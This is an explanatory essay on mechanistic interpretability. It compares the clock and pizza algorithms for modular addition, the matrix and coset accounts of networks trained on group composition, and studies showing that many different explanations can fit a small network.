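Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a clock face, 8 + 7 is 3, because 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and described two algorithms that both begin by placing the numbers around a circle. With 12 numbers, each step is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°.

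The clock algorithm adds the angles. The sum is 450°, a full turn plus 90°, which is the position of 3. Since the network stores coordinates instead of angles, it needs identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y. These require multiplying the coordinates of one input by those of the other, which attention makes possible.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points. The midpoint of 8 and 7 lies inside the circle at 225°. The midpoint of 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, lies at 45°, directly opposite. In fact, all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. To get from the line to the answer, the network doubles the angle: 2 × 225° and 2 × 45° both lead to 90°. For a midpoint (x, y), it can do this approximately with absolute values:

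```
u = |x| - |y|
v = (|x + y| - |x - y|) / √2
```

The midpoint of 8 and 7 is (−0.68, −0.68), which gives u = 0 and v = 0.97. The point (0, 0.97) is at 90°, so the answer is 3. This method doesn't require multiplying the inputs. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, because |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t).

The pizza algorithm fails for two numbers on opposite sides of the circle because their midpoint is always the centre, whatever their sum. For example, 8 and 2, which sum to 10, have the same midpoint as 7 and 1, which sum to 8. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair on opposite sides of one circle is closer together on another.

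For inputs a and b, each circle gives every candidate answer c a score:

```
clock:  cos(w(a + b - c))
pizza:  |cos(w(a - b)/2)| * cos(w(a + b - c))
```

Here w = 2πk/59 is the angle between consecutive numbers on that circle, and the whole number k is the circle's frequency. Both scores are highest when c is the right answer, but the pizza score is also multiplied by a factor that shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle.

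### Telling the clock from the pizza

Zhong and colleagues used two measures based on the formulas to compare a transformer with ordinary attention to one whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value.

Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between a score's gradients with respect to the two input embeddings. The pizza algorithm uses only the average of the embeddings, so its two gradients are identical and the measure is 1. The clock algorithm's gradients generally differ.

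Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the right answer's score among input pairs (a, b) with the same difference a − b, divided by the score's spread over all pairs. It is near 0 if the difference determines the score, as in the pizza algorithm, and near 1 if the difference doesn't matter.

| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
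| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

Distance irrelevance is probably the more informative of the two measures, because constant attention gives both numbers equal weight, which pushes a network towards symmetric gradients whatever else it learns.

When Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. The formulas share a factor, so the clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in a perfect pizza network, and the 75% doesn't mean that this network was mostly a clock.

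The best evidence comes from an intervention that left each network with one circle. The constant-attention network was then right on only 32.8% of pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

They then trained networks between these two extremes by mixing ordinary and constant attention in varying proportions. Most networks with little ordinary attention learned the pizza algorithm, and most with a lot learned the clock algorithm. The switch occurred at a higher share of ordinary attention in wider networks, possibly because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. Some networks had intermediate values and may have used the clock algorithm on some circles and the pizza on others.

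These results cover only networks whose embeddings formed clear circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The comparison therefore excludes most of the networks that learned the task.

### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem splits a problem about remainders into smaller ones. For example, since 12 = 3 × 4, one can find 8 + 7 on a 12-hour clock from the remainders of 15 when divided by 3 and by 4, which are 0 and 3. Among the numbers from 0 to 11, 0, 3, 6 and 9 have the first remainder, and 3, 7 and 11 have the second. Only 3 is on both lists, so it is the answer. Each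 list is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder.

This doesn't work for 59, which is prime. But a neuron can still respond to a set of numbers that are close together on one of the network's circles, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Two of the circles in Zhong and colleagues' pizza network had frequencies of 17 and 3. On the first, numbers that are 7 apart are neighbours, because 7 × 17 is one more than 2 × 59, so the four numbers nearest to 0 are 45, 52, 7 and 14. On the second, they are 19, 39, 20 and 40. The two lists have no numbers in common, so an answer that is this near to 0 on both circles must be 0.

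McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed to separate the right answer from the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four random frequencies modulo 59 give at least a 50% chance that the right answer's score exceeds every other score by a tenth of its own value. That fits the three to seven frequencies that earlier studies found in trained networks.

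They also trained networks with one to four layers and found that replacing the neurons' inputs with fitted sine waves didn't reduce accuracy across many training settings. In the first layer of both clock and pizza networks, the sum of a simple wave in a and a simple wave in b usually fitted well. Later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b.

This is good evidence that the networks have a common structure, but the shared description is loose. McCracken and colleagues themselves say that the proof that neurons respond to approximate cosets applies to any neuron that computes a sine wave. An ideal clock and an ideal pizza would both fit the description, so it can't show that the difference between them was an illusion, although it does distinguish them from a network that had memorised the answers.

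In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock doesn't occur in practice. They took two networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one of each kind, and ran PCA on first-layer neurons that shared a frequency. In both networks, two components explained more than 99% of the variance. The input pairs filled a disc, as midpoints do, whereas a clock would put every pair on the rim. Hundreds of other networks gave similar results.

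However, when Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the earlier measurements, the two designs still differed. The distance between their distributions, which is 0 when the distributions match, was 0.21 for distance irrelevance but 0.78 for gradient symmetricity. They label the second value a very strong difference in their table, yet describe the designs as very close under all metrics. They also report that a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention respond to the sum of the inputs, as a clock's neurons would. Such neurons could affect the output even if they account for little of the variance, which is a familiar problem with PCA.

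Whether the networks are "divergent" thus depends on the level of description.

| Level | Clock and pizza networks |
|---|---|
| Answers | The same |
| Abstract algorithm | The same: several circles each narrow down the answer |
| Arrangement of inputs in the first layer | Nearly the same |
| Gradients of the scores | Different on average, with some overlap |
| Errors after removing circles | Different in the two networks tested |
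| Frequencies | Vary even between runs of one design |

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that all the networks compute the same map from pairs of points on a circle to a single point, by different intermediate steps. But for circular embeddings, that map is modular addition itself, so any network that solves the task this way must compute it. Two algorithms can still differ in their intermediate steps. The same problem arose with the two small networks for a + b − ab in the discussion of chain scores.

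The useful level of description depends on what one wants to predict. The abstract algorithm is enough to predict that a new network will use several circles, but one needs to know whether the network behaves like the Clock or the Pizza algorithm to predict which sums it will get wrong after losing some of those circles.

### Matrices or cosets

Modular addition is a special case of group composition. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. For example, the 120 ways to reorder five objects form a group, where combining two reorderings means applying one after the other. Two research teams have attributed different algorithms to networks trained on group composition.

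In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argue that the networks multiply matrices. These matrices come from a representation in the mathematical sense, which assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. The network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of each candidate answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so this algorithm generalises the clock.

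One network, studied in detail, had 128 hidden neurons and used two representations of reorderings. The sign representation assigns 1 to a reordering that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to one that takes an odd number. The standard representation assigns each reordering a 4 × 4 matrix. Seven neurons were for the sign representation, 119 were for the standard representation, and 2 never fired. Together, the two representations accounted for 85% of the variance in the output scores, and removing the rest did no harm. The product of the standard matrices accounted for only 11% of the variance in the standard neurons, but removing it raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

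McCracken and colleagues say that a 2024 study by Stander and colleagues found a different algorithm in networks trained under identical conditions. They say that these networks work with cosets, and that this refutes the claim that matrix multiplication is universal. They have an interest in this reading because it supports their own theory of approximate cosets.

For reorderings, one coset is the set of all reorderings that move object 1 to place 5. A hypothetical neuron could use this coset by firing when the first reordering moves object 1 to place 3 and the second moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5. The combined reordering must then move object 1 to place 5. A network with enough neurons like this could work out where every object ends up.

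The same activations could support both accounts. There are 25 possible facts of the form "object i goes to place j". Each object has one place and each place has one object, so only 16 of these facts are independent. The standard matrices are 4 × 4, so they also have 16 entries, and these entries carry exactly the same information as the 25 facts. The sign is also a coset label, since it separates even reorderings from odd ones. So a network that tracked only cosets could have the two representations that Chughtai and colleagues found, and removing them would ruin its performance as well.

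Their evidence therefore shows more clearly which information the network uses than how its neurons combine it. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves a result about what networks learn, but a proof that they learn representations would not by itself decide between the accounts. A better test would check whether individual neurons respond to a few particular cosets or to the full range of matrix products.

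Chughtai and colleagues also trained 50 networks on the same task with different random starts. Most often, a network learned two representations, typically sign and standard, but some learned different ones or more than two. The researchers call this weak universality, meaning that the networks share a family of circuits but each uses its own selection. If one network learned sign and standard, and another learned sign and a five-dimensional representation, the Jaccard overlap between their sets of representations would be 1/3, even though both used the same algorithm.

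### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations of a network pass the standard tests, whereas researchers in the earlier cases argued about one or two proposed explanations. A problem is identifiable if only one answer meets the criteria. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on logic gates such as XOR, with so few neurons that they could search every possible circuit, and applied three criteria.

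- A circuit passes if it gives the same answers as the whole network when run alone.
- An interpretation assigns a logic gate to each neuron in a circuit. It passes if one can divide every neuron's activations into 0s and 1s so that the gates are consistent from layer to layer.
- An algorithm passes if its steps can be mapped to neurons so that patching those neurons always changes the answer as the algorithm predicts.

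One network that Méloux and colleagues studied had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and computed XOR perfectly. They found 85 circuits that passed their tests, with an average of 536 passing interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. They also started from candidate algorithms and looked for ways to map them onto the network. They tried only two algorithms, and both passed, with a total of 159 different mappings.

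A smaller made-up network shows how two interpretations can both be consistent:

```
p = ReLU(x1 + 2*x2)
q = ReLU(2*x1 + x2)
r = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)
y = (p + q)/3 - 2*r

x1 x2   p  q  r   y
0  0    0  0  0   0
0  1    2  1  0   1
1  0    1  2  0   1
1  1    3  3  1   0
```

If we count p and q as 1 when they are above 0.5, both compute OR, r computes AND, and the output is "OR but not AND". If we move the threshold to 1.5, p copies x2, q copies x1, and the output is 1 when the copies differ. The hidden layer does part of the computation in the first reading, but in the second it only passes on the inputs and the last step does all of the computation.

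Patching can settle this case. If we run the network on (1,1) but set p to 0, its value on (0,0), the second reading predicts an output of 1, because p now indicates that x2 is 0 while q still indicates that x1 is 1. The actual output is −1, which counts as 0. The first reading passes every such test if we patch p and q together as a single OR.

But patching can't always identify a unique location. One example is the earlier XOR network with two copies of h2, each with an outgoing weight of −1, if outputs above 0.5 count as 1. Patching either copy alone, or both together, has exactly the effect of changing the AND, so all three choices pass as its location. Patching h1 at the same time could rule out the single copies, but the criterion tests one variable at a time.

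These examples show that explanations can fail to be unique because the criteria only require the right answers on a finite set of tests, and a network with spare neurons can give those answers in many ways. Two incompatible explanations are enough to disprove uniqueness, so the result doesn't depend on the exact number of explanations.

The counts, including the 45,543 interpretations, also overstate the number of different ways to compute XOR. Adding a harmless connection to a passing circuit makes another passing circuit, so ten optional connections would turn one circuit into 1,024. Méloux and colleagues also treat explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons.

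As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for circuit interpretations and from 8 to 3,700 for mappings. These counts are lower bounds because the search skipped circuits that contained most of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network on more gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left fewer neurons spare.

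They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and searched only its last layers, which had three neurons each. They found 3,209 circuits that passed. Each would still pass when attached to all of the earlier layers, so the full network has at least that many.

### Stricter criteria or several valid explanations

Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation still didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving out any component. In the example with two copies of h2, this would rule out calling one copy the AND and ignoring the other.

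Another reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and how to change it. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, for example, describe the world differently but make identical predictions. This reply is reasonable when studying one network but less helpful when comparing two, because choosing a different valid explanation for each can create a false difference, as with the pruned subnetworks. If both networks have many valid explanations, they could also share one by chance, which would create a false similarity. A comparison should therefore search both networks for the same candidates by the same procedure.

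Some recent proposals set a weaker standard than finding the one true explanation. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state the assumptions their causal claims depend on. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the intervention doesn't activate a parallel circuit that was previously inactive. That assumption failed in the section on self-repair, where removing neuron p activated neuron s. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests asking whether different methods lead to equivalent features, which is easier to answer than whether any of them found the true ones.

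### Testing a comparison on algorithms written by hand

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to tell whether two networks share an algorithm without first describing it. They tested their method on transformers with known algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and converted each into a transformer. They then generated 100 variants of each transformer, with different architectures and weights but the same algorithm.

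To compare networks A and B, the method takes a variant of A and measures whether A's activations are closer to the variant's or to B's, allowing for linear transformations. It does the same starting from B, and repeats both steps with many variants. If A and B use the same algorithm, B should be about as close to A as a typical variant is, so B should be closer about half the time. If they use different algorithms, A's variants should nearly always be closer. The score, called congruity, is 1 when the comparisons split evenly and 0 when they all have the same result.

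Congruity was high for networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The score can therefore show degrees of similarity, which suits the clock and pizza algorithms better than a yes-or-no answer. Networks that use those two algorithms would be a natural next test.

Using variants also helps with the problem that Theiss and colleagues found in comparing activations directly. Sun and Toneva sample many function-preserving changes instead of relying on one network. But the result depends on sampling the right changes, and training a network doesn't produce a list of variants that share its algorithm.

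They applied the method to GPT-2 and Pythia models on the John and Mary task, making variants by altering components outside the circuits that earlier studies had found. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier reports that the families use different circuits, but shared training data could also explain some of the similarity within each family. Because the variants depend on the known circuits, an error in a circuit would also affect the comparison.

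### What may change in large models

XOR has four possible inputs, so a circuit can easily match all the answers by coincidence. A language task can have far more inputs, and each additional one can eliminate some false explanations. Language models also learn many tasks at once and are vastly larger than the small networks. In the small networks, learning more tasks reduced the number of explanations, but greater size increased it. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger in a language model, and nobody can list all the circuits of a large model to check.

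*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) made the search manageable by testing every subset of a small, preselected group of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. High-confidence answers may therefore be better for comparing two models, though the search would miss any alternative circuits that use neurons outside the chosen group.

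It also matters whether the alternative circuits do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the inputs to Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis method and found circuits that were not interchangeable. These results don't contradict each other, because the papers varied different things. Comparing any one circuit may be good enough if the alternatives are interchangeable, but otherwise the conclusion about what two models share may depend on the settings.

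Modular addition is also unusual because mathematicians already knew the structures found in the networks. Researchers could recognise circles, matrices and cosets and derive formulas to test. For many language tasks, researchers have no such theory to help them decide what to look for.
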